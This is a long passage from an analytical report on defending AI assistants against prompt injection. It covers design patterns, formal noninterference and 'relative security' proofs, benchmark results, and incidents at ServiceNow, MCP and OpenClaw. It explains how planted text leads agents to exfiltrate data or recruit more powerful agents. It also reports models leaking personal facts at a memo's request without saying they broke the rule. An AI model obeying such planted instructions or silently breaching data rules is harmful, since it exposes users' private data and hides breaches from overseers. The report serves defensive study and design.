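Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose assistants built on current models can offer reliable security guarantees. They describe six design patterns that make assistants more secure by making some tasks impossible. Five of the patterns limit how outside text can affect the assistant.

| Pattern | How it limits the model | What the assistant loses | What planted text can still do |
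|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Most of its flexibility | Nothing, because the model never reads it |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Tasks whose next step depends on what the last one found | Change the details of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
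| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't divide this way | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools never sees outside text, and a quarantined model reads it | Little, for most office requests | Corrupt the quarantined model's answer |
| Code then execute | As in the dual LLM pattern, but the plan is a full program | Little, for most office requests | Corrupt values that the program uses |

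CaMeL follows the last of these. The sixth pattern, context minimisation, deals with hostile text in the user's prompt, such as a passage copied from a web page. For example, the assistant turns the request into a database query, then deletes the original wording before the model writes its answer.

An assistant restricted to a fixed list of tools can still be dangerous. If it can only find and move files, planted text could still make it put sensitive ones on a public network drive. Map-reduce is stricter. If an employee wants this month's invoices sent to the accounts department, a separate model looks at each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file could be mislabeled as an invoice and sent to accounts, but it can't add other files or change the recipient.

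For a mail and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think the choice and order of actions should very rarely depend on untrusted data, so a fixed plan would limit the assistant little. Narisetty and colleagues are less optimistic, and give the example of an assistant told to read a stranger's email and, if it is a meeting request, add it to the calendar. The stranger's text then has to influence an action. A program can include that condition, but somebody still has to decide which actions a stranger may trigger. They call this the deepest open problem with such defences.

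### A runtime with a proof

Labels protect data only if the software tracks them correctly. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found two gaps in CaMeL's tracking. One appears when a program skips a step. Suppose a program clears a flag only if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, that step never runs, so CaMeL doesn't label the flag as depending on the balance. If a later step sends an email whenever the flag is still set, the recipient learns that the balance is high.

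The other gap is in the ordinary code that restarts CaMeL's interpreter after a failure. A policy check can reveal one bit of private data by blocking or allowing an attempt, and nothing tracks what leaks over repeated attempts, so an entire secret could escape bit by bit. An outsider cannot write the plan, so an attacker could probably use either gap only if the plan happened to have the right structure. But both gaps mean that the labels do not follow the data everywhere. CaMeL's developers did not prove their design sound, and called formal work on it a "crucial direction".

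Garby and colleagues built a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label and every operation passes the labels on. They proved that all programs in the language satisfy noninterference, which means that what an outsider sees doesn't depend on private data. Because a model's answers are partly random, this means that changing the private data doesn't change the probability of what the outsider sees. The theorem doesn't cover what an outsider could learn from whether the program finishes.

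Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the theorem. The proofs also cover the interpreter that runs the assistant and calls the model, which the researchers believe is a first. The researchers have to assume that the model's answers follow a fixed probability distribution for any given conversation, and the proofs do not cover the code that contacts the model over the network.

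Strict enforcement would make some ordinary tasks impossible. For example, an assistant could not pay a bill described in a file, because the file is untrusted and the payment tool accepts only trusted input. LLMbda has an "endorse" operation that lets a program explicitly accept a piece of untrusted data as trusted. The researchers proved that endorsing data cannot release secrets, though it can let false data determine a payment.

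They then wrote an assistant in LLMbda, called Randori. It tests its plan on artificial data until the plan works, so error messages from real outside data never influence the plan. They tested Randori on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in which some of the material the assistant reads contains injections. They ran each combination of 16 tasks and nine attacks three times. In the table, "harder attacks" are those where the plan for the user's task could include the tools the attacker needs.

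| System | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Harder attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75% | 65% | 139 of 141 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75% | 63.4% | 141 of 141 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 59.5% | 141 of 141 |
| Randori without endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5% | 60.2% | 141 of 141 |
| Randori without endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% | 56.2% | 141 of 141 |
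| CaMeL without policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 71.1% | 141 of 141 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 72.2% | 138 of 141 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 30% | 134 of 134 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 41.5% | 141 of 141 |

Policy checks roughly halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed. CaMeL's developers had reported a much smaller drop, with 77% of AgentDojo tasks completed under attack compared with 84% for an undefended assistant. Their test used a different model, o3, and covered more than banking, where several tasks require the assistant to act on an untrusted file. Policies also caused a large drop on AgentDojo's tasks for Slack, a workplace chat service. A design called TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 tasks with its policies off and eight with them on, while CaMeL completed seven. TypeGuard's developers say that many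 of the tasks involve "flows that no secure policy would admit".

Garby and colleagues are comparing a rival with their own system, and they use only 16 tasks. The 95% confidence intervals are therefore wide, running from about 56% to 94% for Randori with GPT-5.2 and from 11% to 64% for CaMeL with its checks on. The security results are also limited. The system resisted the attack in all 141 runs, but these repeat 47 combinations of task and attack, so they establish only that it resists at least about 92% of such attacks.

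In the two-thirds of combinations outside the harder group, the attack needed a tool that the user's plan would never call. Fixing the plan in advance defeated nearly all of these attacks without any labels. The exceptions were two runs of CaMeL without policy checks, in which the user had asked the assistant to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that would carry out any tool commands in the file, so the attacker could again choose which tools to call.

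Randori failed in two of its 1,296 attacked runs. Both times, the user had asked it to make a payment according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false bill. Turning endorsement off blocks this attack, but it also blocks the genuine payment. The software can't distinguish the two payments, because in both cases the user asked for a payment based on a file they named.

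### A less strict rule

Noninterference rules out much of what people want an assistant to do. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of a calendar assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with the times its user is free. A stranger who sends a request learns something about the user's calendar, as the user intended, but noninterference forbids this. The established alternative, declassification, is to write a policy for each task that lists what the assistant may release. Writing these policies takes work, and they don't identify what an injection adds.

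An assistant also isn't necessarily insecure when its model obeys a planted instruction. If a stranger's email says only "send your calendar" and the assistant sends it, the stranger learns no more than they would have from a genuine meeting request.

Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, instead compares the assistant with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan, fixed before either reads untrusted text. Both run under the same runtime monitor, ordinary software outside the model that allows or denies each tool call. The only difference is that the reference agent's model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The assistant is relatively secure if every leak it has is also possible for the reference agent.

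In this theory, a leak is a pair of runs with different private data in which the attacker sends the same content but sees different results. For each leak in the real assistant, the reference agent must have a pair of runs with the same two sets of private data in which the attacker also sees a difference. The attacker may send the reference agent different content from what it sent the real assistant. The calendar assistant therefore passes, because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same calendar.

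In an example Dongol calls Reset Code, the assistant also has access to a password reset code left over from another task, and the planted instruction asks for that code as well. The real assistant may send it, and an attacker could then distinguish one code from another. The reference agent would not send the code no matter what email it received, so the assistant is not relatively secure. This result doesn't require a rule about reset codes, because the plan defines what the assistant may disclose.

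But the definition can be too lenient. For example, an assistant might tell strangers whether a number they guess matches a secret. For any two possible secrets, some guess would distinguish them, so an injection that reveals the whole secret at once counts as relatively secure. Dongol offers a stronger version that excludes this case by requiring the attacker to choose the substitute message without regard to the secret.

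Relative security also limits only the additional information that injections cause an assistant to reveal. If a plan sends the firm's price list to anyone who asks, the assistant can still be relatively secure even though any competitor can get the list. But a reviewer can check the plan separately, without considering injection. Dongol proves that if the reference agent reveals no more than a certain amount, a relatively secure assistant stays within the same limit.

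### The fence theorem

The main theorem concerns a fence, a rule in the runtime monitor that withdraws tools once the assistant has read untrusted content. In Dongol's example, a user named Alice asks her assistant to summarise an email sent by an attacker. The assistant looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. The email tells the assistant to fetch a web page whose address contains the account number.

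Without a fence, the model may follow the attacker's instructions, and the attacker's server receives the number. This is a leak because the reference agent would have fetched nothing. In the Fenced Summariser version, the monitor withdraws the fetching tool when the assistant reads the email. The model may still try to fetch the page, but the monitor blocks the request and the attacker sees nothing. Alice still gets her summary because her task never required fetching a page.

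The theorem generalises this example to every possible plan. An assistant with a fence is relatively secure if these conditions hold:

- The fence withdraws every tool that a planted instruction could call, no later than the first untrusted read.
- Nothing gives those tools back afterwards.
- Each planted instruction produces a single tool call, and the moments at which the model obeys follow a schedule fixed in advance.
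- The attacker sees the content and order of the assistant's messages, but not their timing.

Under these conditions, it doesn't matter what the email says or how the model interprets it. The result covers tasks that end. It also covers an assistant that runs indefinitely, if the model must eventually stop obeying planted instructions and return to the plan.

The proof matches the two agents step by step. Before the first untrusted read, the agents behave alike because the model has seen no injected instructions. After that read, the monitor silently refuses any injected call, and the reference agent waits during that step. The monitor gives both agents the same answer to every call in the plan. An attacker therefore sees the same messages from both. Dongol checked this theorem and the verdicts on 25 example agents in Isabelle/HOL, a proof-checking program, in about 31,600 lines. Claude Code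 helped generate the proofs, but Isabelle checked every one.

Software that withdraws an assistant's tools must do so at the right time. If the assistant reads an email and then an account number while it still has its tools, an injected call can run before the software withdraws them. Withdrawing them after the email but before the account number is better but still not enough, because the assistant's memory may hold private data from an earlier session.

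A fence also blocks legitimate actions. Dongol models the theft through GitHub's connector, in which a public issue led an assistant to publish private data in a pull request, a proposed change to the code. A fence that stops the assistant from opening pull requests after it reads an issue prevents the theft. But the user had asked the assistant to deal with the open issues, which may require a pull request, and the fence would block that too.

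### Approving a tool or a message

An assistant that must send something after reading untrusted text needs another kind of protection. In the Tool Approval example, the assistant reads an email, Alice approves a reply, and the assistant sends it. Her approval permits the next use of the sending tool, whatever the message contains. If the model follows a planted instruction just after she approves, it can send her private data instead. Sending that data also uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the reply she wanted.

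In Call Approval, Alice approves the exact message and the monitor allows only that message, so an injected call can succeed only if it sends the same words. An attacker who sees only the content and order of messages gains nothing, so this assistant is relatively secure at that level.

An attacker who can measure timing can still learn a little private information. Suppose the planted instruction tells the model to send a private value. If that value matches the reply Alice approved, the monitor lets the injected message through and the reply leaves one step early. Otherwise, the reply leaves at the planned time. The attacker learns whether the private value equals the approved reply, which is usually of little use.

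Dongol's other examples show how much security depends on details. An assistant with CaMeL-style labels is relatively secure when it drafts a reply from private notes and a stranger's email, but only because the monitor blocks every reply, including legitimate ones. If the plan instead sends "1" or "0" depending on the quarantined model's answer, the monitor allows either message because both are public. But a planted instruction can make the answer depend on the notes, so the choice of message reveals private information. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to prevent this leak, but Dongol did not model it.

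Restricting the assistant to a list of approved addresses has a similar weakness. If the assistant may fetch only a newsletter, the newsletter's address can't carry a secret. But an attacker's instruction can make the assistant fetch the newsletter only when the secret has a certain value, so an attacker who sees whether the request happens learns one bit. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so the model can distinguish it from instructions, fails in the theory however the text is marked, because the theory lets the attacker choose how the model responds to marked text.

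### What the theory leaves out

Relative security applies only to assistants that fix a plan first, which is its biggest restriction. Many assistants instead let the model choose each call as it goes. They have no plan for a reference agent to follow, so the theory can't be used to assess them. A fence could still block dangerous calls in such an assistant, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee the result.

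A monitor that refuses everything is also relatively secure. The reference agent runs under the same monitor, so it becomes as useless as the assistant, and comparing the two shows no difference. Anyone who relies on a proof of relative security has to check separately that the assistant still completes its tasks.

Dongol excludes side channels, attacks that make the assistant act without leaking anything, and mistakes by the model that writes the plan. The theory therefore doesn't cover a thief who gets a false bank account number into a payment form. It also doesn't cover a search engine run by the attacker, which could adapt its answers to the assistant's queries.

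The fixed-schedule condition is also a substantial simplification. A private value in a real model's context, or the monitor's refusal of an earlier call, may affect when the model obeys an instruction. Dongol leaves such models to future work. A fence may also not be enough if an instruction can run a whole program, since the program could copy a secret into a message that the plan was already going to send. Running injected programs on a separate copy of the assistant's memory prevents this, as long as the fence covers their reads as well as their calls.

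The theorems also rest on seven assumptions about how the assistant is deployed:

1. *Trusted execution*: a trusted interpreter runs the plan, and the model can't skip or change its steps.
2. *Complete mediation*: the model can't use a tool or read an untrusted source without going through the monitor, which handles requests one by one.
3. *Mediated reads*: the monitor has to allow each read before the untrusted content reaches the model.
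4. *Silent denials*: a refused request has no effect that the attacker can see.
5. *Limited observation*: the attacker can't see the monitor's state or the assistant's internal steps. Showing an answer to the user must not, for example, load an image from outside.
6. *Fresh sessions*: starting a new session clears everything the model has retained from untrusted content.
7. *Trusted channels*: the attacker can't write to any source that the assistant treats as trusted. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders doesn't qualify.

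These assumptions are hard to meet, and the flaws found in Copilot and ChatGPT violated several of them. EchoLeak relied on the display loading an image, both products' sandboxes had unchecked connections, and Reprompt and SearchLeak passed off an attacker's words as the user's. Controls on the model's tool calls would not have stopped these thefts if the provider had left the same gaps around them.

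Some of the assumptions can be repaired when they fail. Dongol models a 2024 attack on ChatGPT in which a web page planted an instruction in the assistant's long-term memory, causing it to leak data from later conversations. The attack broke the assumption that new sessions start fresh, because each one loaded the memory. If the monitor treats loading the memory as an untrusted read and withdraws the relevant tools at that point, the theorem applies again.

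### Tests against an attacker who knows the defence

Proofs about a design don't show how well a particular product follows it. Narisetty and colleagues point out that developers have tested protections outside the model mostly against fixed lists of attacks. Defences inside the model also looked strong when tested this way, until Nasr and colleagues used attacks adapted to each defence.

Progent checks each tool call against a list of permissions. Developers can add it to an existing assistant, whereas CaMeL requires them to rebuild the assistant. Ordinary software enforces Progent's permissions, but a language model writes them and can widen them in response to what the tools return. Researchers tested Progent with an adaptive attack that targeted this model by presenting the harmful action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised.

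The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and eight user tasks from each of three parts of AgentDojo. They ran the whole test three times.

| Condition | Banking attacks that succeeded | Slack attacks that succeeded | Office attacks that succeeded | Average | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.0% | 58.3% | 0% | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 1.9% | 10.8% | 0% | 4.2% | 27.1% |
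| Progent, adaptive attack | 3.7% | 4.2% | 0% | 2.6% | 25.8% |

Progent reduced successful attacks to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. This is encouraging because defences inside the model did badly against adaptive attacks. But the adaptive attack may have been weak. The researchers think its milder wording, meant to mislead the model that writes permissions, also made the assistant less likely to obey. The office tasks add nothing to the comparison because the assistant resisted those attacks even when undefended.

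Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools based on this approach, and they describe the results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed. They didn't try automated searches for better wording, or attacks that use only actions the assistant is already allowed to take. The second would be the more important test, because a permission check can't stop those attacks. They conclude only that their result is consistent with such defences being harder to beat.

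With the protection, the assistant completed about 26% of its tasks in the adaptive test, compared with 45% undefended, and made roughly 15 times as many calls to a language model per task. The drop in completed tasks might be smaller with a stronger model.

### What a provider could guarantee

For requests that end with an answer on the employee's screen, a fence could be a default comparable to parameterised queries. When the purchasing employee asks what a supplier has written about delivery dates, the assistant doesn't need to contact anyone after reading the mail. A provider could build the fence into the product for every customer. The provider also controls the interpreter, the display, the sandbox and the memory, so it can satisfy most of the seven assumptions itself.

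A provider could then promise that, in such tasks, no email can make the assistant send private data out, within the theorem's limits. Unlike the protection from a low attack success rate, that guarantee doesn't weaken with repeated attempts. Providers whose assistants let the model choose each call would first have to redesign those assistants.

When a request ends with a message to an outsider, the best available default is probably to have the employee approve the exact message. The provider can guarantee that the assistant sends only what the employee approved, but not that the employee read it carefully. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. The provider could remove invisible characters from the message, but the employee may still overlook a confidential figure in an otherwise sensible paragraph.

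Certifying each connector separately would not be enough. In Dongol's example, an assistant that can only read mail or only fetch web pages is relatively secure, but one that can do both leaks data. A fence can cover any combination of connectors, provided the monitor knows which sources outsiders can write to and which tools have effects that outsiders can see. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed made clear how to determine where data comes from. FIDES, another design that uses labels, treats data as trusted if its label is forgotten.

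In the firm of 500, suppliers may be able to upload documents to a shared folder that looks internal, or add events to an employee's calendar. The provider's software can't reliably infer these arrangements from a connector's name. It also can't determine who may see the price list, and a label policy must specify this to allow an honest reply and block a theft. The provider could treat every source as untrusted until the firm says otherwise. How much less useful this would make the assistant depends on how often employees need it to act on what it has read, and the firm can find out only through a trial with their own tasks.

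## Whether a provider's protection survives integration

A provider tests an assistant before selling it, but the firm of 500 then connects it to files, tools and other agents in a combination the provider may never have tried. As Willison argues, components that are each safe alone can leak data when combined. In Dongol's Reset Code example, a small case of this, an instruction planted during one task could reach a secret left over from another.

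### One connector at a time

Suppose the firm starts with an assistant that has no connectors and then makes four additions. Different people ask for them, each for a good reason.

| Step | What the firm adds | What the assistant gains | Worst likely result of a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared files, which only employees can write to | Private data | None, because no outsider's text reaches the model |
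| 2 | A supplier portal, which the assistant can only read | Untrusted content | A false answer, such as a wrong delivery date |
| 3 | A tool that sends text messages to any phone number | An outbound channel | A stranger's phone receives the price list |
| 4 | The finance department's agent, which can edit supplier records | The power to change data | A supplier's bank account number changes |

After step 3 the assistant meets all the conditions for data theft, although no connector supplied more than one of them. Any two of those three connectors would have been fairly safe. For example, an outsider could not plant an instruction if the assistant had the files and the text messages but no portal. An administrator who examined each new connector separately, or even every pair, would have approved them all.

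Adding a connector can create a risk even when that connector looks harmless. If the firm had connected the shared files last, the risk of theft would have begun when it added a read-only tool.

Step 4 adds a different kind of harm. Microsoft (2026) describes an agent's capabilities as effectively equivalent to running code in a sandbox made up of everything its tools can do. An attacker who influences the agent's plan can use all of those tools. If the agent can call a second agent, the attacker can use that agent's tools too.

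### ServiceNow's agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks and other internal services. Its Now Assist product includes AI agents for particular jobs, such as sorting incident tickets. A feature called agent discovery lets an agent that can't finish a task find another agent to help. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni published an attack that exploited it.

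AppOmni's Aaron Costello created a ServiceNow user who could file tickets but not read other people's, and planted an instruction in one of that user's tickets. When an administrator had the ticket-sorting agent process the ticket, that agent called a more powerful one, which could read and edit records. The second agent opened a restricted ticket and copied its contents into the attacker's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user extra privileges and to email data out.

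In the main demonstration, the stolen data went into a ticket inside the company's own system. The attacker was a low-ranking user who could read that ticket, so a filter on traffic leaving the company would have missed the theft.

Three default settings made the recruitment possible. The default model supported agent discovery, and ServiceNow automatically put agents deployed to the same channel into one team and marked each agent as discoverable when a customer published it. The agents worked with the administrator's permissions rather than those of the person who wrote the ticket, as in Hardy's story of the confused deputy. The attack also needed tools that could run without a person approving each action.

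ServiceNow told AppOmni that all this was intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* also reports that the company confirmed the design was deliberate. The design is defensible, since agents that can call on each other can finish more work, and customers can change the settings. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer* describes a switch that controls whether an agent is discoverable.

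AppOmni advises customers to require approval for powerful tools, divide agents into separate teams and monitor what the agents do. It launched a monitoring product for ServiceNow's agents on 19 November 2025, so it has a commercial interest in the last recommendation. Customers can follow the other two using only existing settings.

ServiceNow could have prevented the attack as Costello demonstrated it by putting each new agent in its own team by default, because the ticket-sorting agent would have had no other agent to recruit. Customers who wanted agents to cooperate could still have grouped them, but would then have needed to check which powers each group combined. Updating the documentation instead leaves customers with the kind of hardening guide that CISA wants manufacturers to make unnecessary.

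A separate ServiceNow flaw shows how much a flaw's danger can depend on the other components present. In October 2025 AppOmni reported that an attacker who knew only a person's email address could impersonate that person to ServiceNow's chatbot. Costello considered impersonation alone a relatively small risk. But the application came with an agent that could create records almost anywhere, and by combining impersonation with that agent, he could create an administrator account for himself.

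ServiceNow fixed the impersonation flaw within a week and had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. It also removed the record-editing agent that Costello had used in the attack through tickets. This protected customers who had never examined their agents, but it left the other defaults in place. The AI Agent Index, a survey of AI agents hosted by MIT, found no published safety evaluations or outside tests of ServiceNow's agents, so customers had little evidence about them beyond their own checks.

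### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created for connecting tools to assistants, each set of tools comes from a program called a server. The assistant's application contains a client, which requests the server's list of tools and gives their descriptions to the model. When the model generates a tool call, the client passes it to the server and returns the result.

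A server can run on another company's machine or on the user's own. The client usually starts a local server itself and exchanges messages with it directly, an arrangement called stdio. A configuration setting specifies which command the client runs, so anyone who can change that setting can choose what the computer runs.

Four researchers at OX Security looked for products that let unauthorized people change the setting. In *Anthropic Said It's 'Expected Behavior,'* Dumbris (2026) reports that they worked from November 2025 to April 2026 and filed more than 30 reports. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* lists flaws in ten products. Some accepted the setting from anyone who could open a web page, and in the code editor Windsurf, a prompt injection could change it without any action by the user. Three of the ten products had patches when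 OX published its list.

OX wanted Anthropic to fix the problem once, in the official software development kits, the ready-made code developers use to add MCP, but Anthropic declined. OX says Anthropic regards stdio as a secure default and thinks developers should clean up their own input, but VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that the only word Anthropic put on record was "expected".

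The Model Context Protocol project's security policy gives a fuller defence. Starting a local server means running a program, so starting a malicious one is enough to let it execute code. The policy states that "the SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox", and that anyone who runs servers with reduced privileges is responsible for isolating them. Cantina, a security firm, notes that the project's guidance also calls for explicit consent, transparency and sandboxing when a user sets up a local server.

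This defence is sound for a server that the user knowingly chose, since no development kit can make a hostile program safe to run. It is weaker when the command comes from a stranger's web request. The product's developer is then directly at fault, but many developers made the same mistake. A development kit could guard against it by default, as web frameworks eventually did with SQL injection.

But OX's remedy has problems. It proposes that the kits run only commands that are on an approved list or declared in a manifest. One of the ten products, Upsonic, already had an approved list, and the researchers got around it through the extra instructions that approved programs accept. A strict list would also break servers that start in unusual ways. A change to the kits would not protect everyone instantly, as OX says it would, because developers would first have to adopt the new version and,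 for software on people's own machines, users would have to install it.

A default closer to the project's own guidance would show a person the exact command and run it only after they approve. That would probably stop a planted instruction from silently adding a server to a code editor. Products that run unattended could refuse any change that arrives through a public web page. These defaults would have prevented many of the attacks OX describes. Its estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable installations is a poor measure of how many, because a stranger can attack software that uses stdio only if they can reach the setting.

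No such default protects a firm that chooses to install a server that turns out to be malicious. OX placed a malicious test entry in nine of the 11 online server directories it tried. Better vetting by the directories would reduce this risk for everyone, but only the firm can check which servers its employees have installed.

A trustworthy server can become unsafe when other servers are connected to the same assistant. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server*, which covers a connector to software that stores passwords and keys, warns that a malicious server can override a trusted server's tools. A remote server can also change its tools after the customer has approved them. HashiCorp excludes flaws in the underlying model from its threat model, which is reasonable because it doesn't make the model. But if the model's provider similarly excludes other companies' servers, only the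 customer is responsible for testing the combination.

### OpenClaw on the open internet

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and connect to services such as email and calendars. Peter Steinberger created it under the name Clawdbot, and it was briefly called Moltbot. The number of installations that anyone could reach over the internet grew from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in the last week of January 2026, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*.

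Sources disagree about whether the default settings caused this exposure. Censys says that OpenClaw by default accepted connections only from the machine it ran on, and that the documentation recommended an encrypted tunnel for remote use. On this account, owners exposed their own assistants. But according to Techzine, the security company SecurityScorecard says that OpenClaw by default accepted connections through every network interface, including any that faced the internet.

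Both may be partly right. In *40,000 OpenClaw Instances Exposed, And the Number Is Growing*, Samer blames the default in Docker, a common system for packaging and running software. If that is correct, an ordinary installation could have been closed while a Docker installation was open. Samer's post is only a few lines long, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

Counts of exposed OpenClaw installations vary with the method and date. Censys found 21,639 on 31 January. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard found 40,214, on 28,663 internet addresses, and said the number was still rising. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* describes a public list with more than 250,000 entries.

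Censys found that most publicly reachable installations still required a secret token, so people who could reach one could not necessarily control it. But SecurityScorecard classed 63% of the installations it found as vulnerable, and about a third (12,812) had flaws that could let an attacker run code on the machine. Bitdefender warns that an attacker who controls one of these assistants could reach stored passwords, local files and browser sessions.

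OpenClaw version 2026.1.29, released on 29 January, fixed the known vulnerabilities, but most of the installations SecurityScorecard found were running older versions. Unlike a hosted provider, OpenClaw's developers could only publish a new version and rely on owners to install it.

A default that accepted only local connections would have protected owners who never meant to put the assistant online. It would not have stopped owners who deliberately changed the setting, although OpenClaw could refuse public connections unless the owner had set up a token and installed current security fixes. Public exposure is also unusually easy to check. An owner can test from another network whether the assistant answers, which takes minutes and requires no skill in attacking language models. Censys ran a similar test on thousands of other people's machines.

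That check would not reveal what the owner had added to the assistant. OpenClaw accepts skills, which are packages of written instructions for particular tasks, and owners can get them from community sources. *Clawdrain* (2026) identifies the origin of these skills as an important trust boundary. Even a private installation can follow a harmful skill, so the owner also has to check which skills are installed.

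### What staff accounts can already reach

In all these cases, the damage depends on what the assistant can reach, and much of that is determined by the permissions people had before it was deployed. ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* explains that tools run as the logged-in user so the records show who was responsible for each action. This helps investigators, but it also gives the agent every permission the user has.

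Suppose an employee at the firm of 500 moves from payroll to purchasing and keeps her access to the salary folder. Before the firm added the assistant, this mattered only if she went looking in the folder or someone broke into her account. The assistant gets no permissions beyond hers, but it can search everything she can open. An outsider can therefore plant an instruction in a supplier's email that directs the assistant to the salary folder, even if she has forgotten the folder exists.

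The firm can fix this by removing her access to the folder, which takes no knowledge of prompt injection. The provider can't decide who should see salaries, but before an administrator switches on a file connector, it could list the folders that an unusually large number of employees can open.

Removing outdated permissions still leaves an assistant with more access than most requests need. To answer a question about delivery dates, it needs the supplier's messages and perhaps an order form, but the purchasing employee is also entitled to open contracts and price lists, so the assistant can open them too. OpenAI advises companies to "constrain authority to the task at hand" and to use stronger controls where an agent could do more harm. A firm that buys a finished assistant can narrow its access for each request only if the provider has built a way to do so.

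ServiceNow offers a similar protection called role masking, which can limit the privileges an agent uses. Adversa AI, a security vendor, judges in *ServiceNow AI Agents Security Risks* that role masking and human supervision only partly offset the risks. Its rating covers the documented default configuration, so a customer who tightens the settings may do better. The company that sells the agent could also start every agent with minimal privileges and let customers add more.

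### Permission to read and permission to send

Even well-chosen permissions usually don't specify which facts an assistant may put into a particular tool call. In the firm, the assistant may read a customer's payment history to answer an employee's question, but it shouldn't include that history when it books a courier.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested whether models respect this difference. They gave five models an invented person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked for a neutral product offer, written as a tool call with fields for all four facts. Five of every six sessions also included an untrusted memo with a request for some or all of the facts. The request was presented as anything from a preference to an order from a compliance manager. The researchers varied how clearly the rules prohibited sending the facts, and counted a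 leak when the model copied at least one into the call.

| Rule given to the model | DeepSeek models that leaked | Claude models that leaked | All sessions that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 12 | 8 of 18 | 20 of 30 |
| Share as little data as possible | 9 of 12 | 9 of 18 | 18 of 30 |
| Do not send these four facts | 5 of 12 | 9 of 18 | 14 of 30 |
| Do not send them for this purpose, whatever a memo says | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 | 8 of 30 |

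Stricter rules stopped the two DeepSeek models from leaking but made almost no difference to the three Claude models. A company that tested its rules on one model could therefore get a very different result after switching to another. In sessions with a leak, the models revealed an average of 3.25 of the four facts.

The experiment used one task and one form, and tested each model only once on each combination of rule and memo. The Claude models tested were older: Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. The researchers recorded the calls on their own machine and never sent them, so the study measures attempted disclosures, not actual thefts. The study is better evidence that written rules can fail than of how often they fail in products.

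Users might not notice such a leak. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions and never wrote that they were making an exception to the rule. An employee who sees only a summary like "drafted an offer" would have no reason to suspect that the offer included a customer's income.

Dong and colleagues propose a runtime monitor that checks each value in a call against its permitted purpose, destination and field. In a small test with recorded calls, their prototype blocked all 21 prohibited calls and allowed all three permitted ones. It detects exact copies and certain conversions registered in advance, but would miss a paraphrase. It also needs complete and accurate labels for where each fact came from.

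A simpler default would be to leave unnecessary fields out of the form. If a courier-booking tool has no payment history field and no open-ended notes box, the model has nowhere to enter a customer's payment history. The connector's maker can do this for every customer. When a field is sometimes appropriate, such as income in a loan application, the firm has to specify the purposes for which the assistant may fill it in, then test that the monitor enforces them.

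### Whether the provider chose the combination

Supporters of provider responsibility can reply that unsafe combinations are often defaults too. ServiceNow, not its customers, created agent discovery and decided that new agents should join the same team. ServiceNow strengthened this reply by calling the behaviour intended, because a company can't easily blame a customer's misconfiguration for a result it designed. A provider that advertises a catalogue of connectors also knows that customers will use several at once. It can decide which connectors to combine by default, and what happens when an administrator adds the connector that makes theft possible.

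This argument is good when the same company builds the assistant and supplies the connectors. If the firm of 500 got its supplier portal and texting tool from the provider's catalogue, the provider could have withdrawn the texting tool whenever the assistant read the portal, or required an employee to approve the exact message. The argument is weaker for a server that an employee finds online, because the provider doesn't know what that server really does. It is weaker still for OpenClaw, where the owner puts the whole system together.

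Some unsafe combinations also form without anyone adding a connector. In the firm's example, step 1 brought in no outsider's text because only employees could write to the shared files. That changes once someone in purchasing lets a supplier upload invoices to one of the folders. The assistant's tools and settings stay the same, so unless its software tracks who can write to each folder, only a new check of the deployment would reveal the change.

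## Whether integrators can verify their own deployments

The firm controls its shared folders, so it can notice when a supplier gains permission to upload to one, while the provider may never find out. That is a good reason for integrators to check their own deployments, but it doesn't mean they can do it well.

### Checking one deployment

Suppose the firm of 500 has connected its assistant to mail, shared files, the supplier portal and the tool that sends text messages. A full check could run as follows:

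1. List the data, tools and outbound channels. For each source, the firm also records who can write to it, which is how it would catch the supplier's uploads. Mail and text messages are obvious channels. Image loading, the sandbox and saved documents are channels too, and the firm mostly has to ask the provider about those.
2. Write a threat model, a short account of who might attack, what they can write to, what they know and what they want. The firm should assume that a stranger knows an employee's name and which assistant the firm uses, since an email signature and a job advertisement can reveal both.
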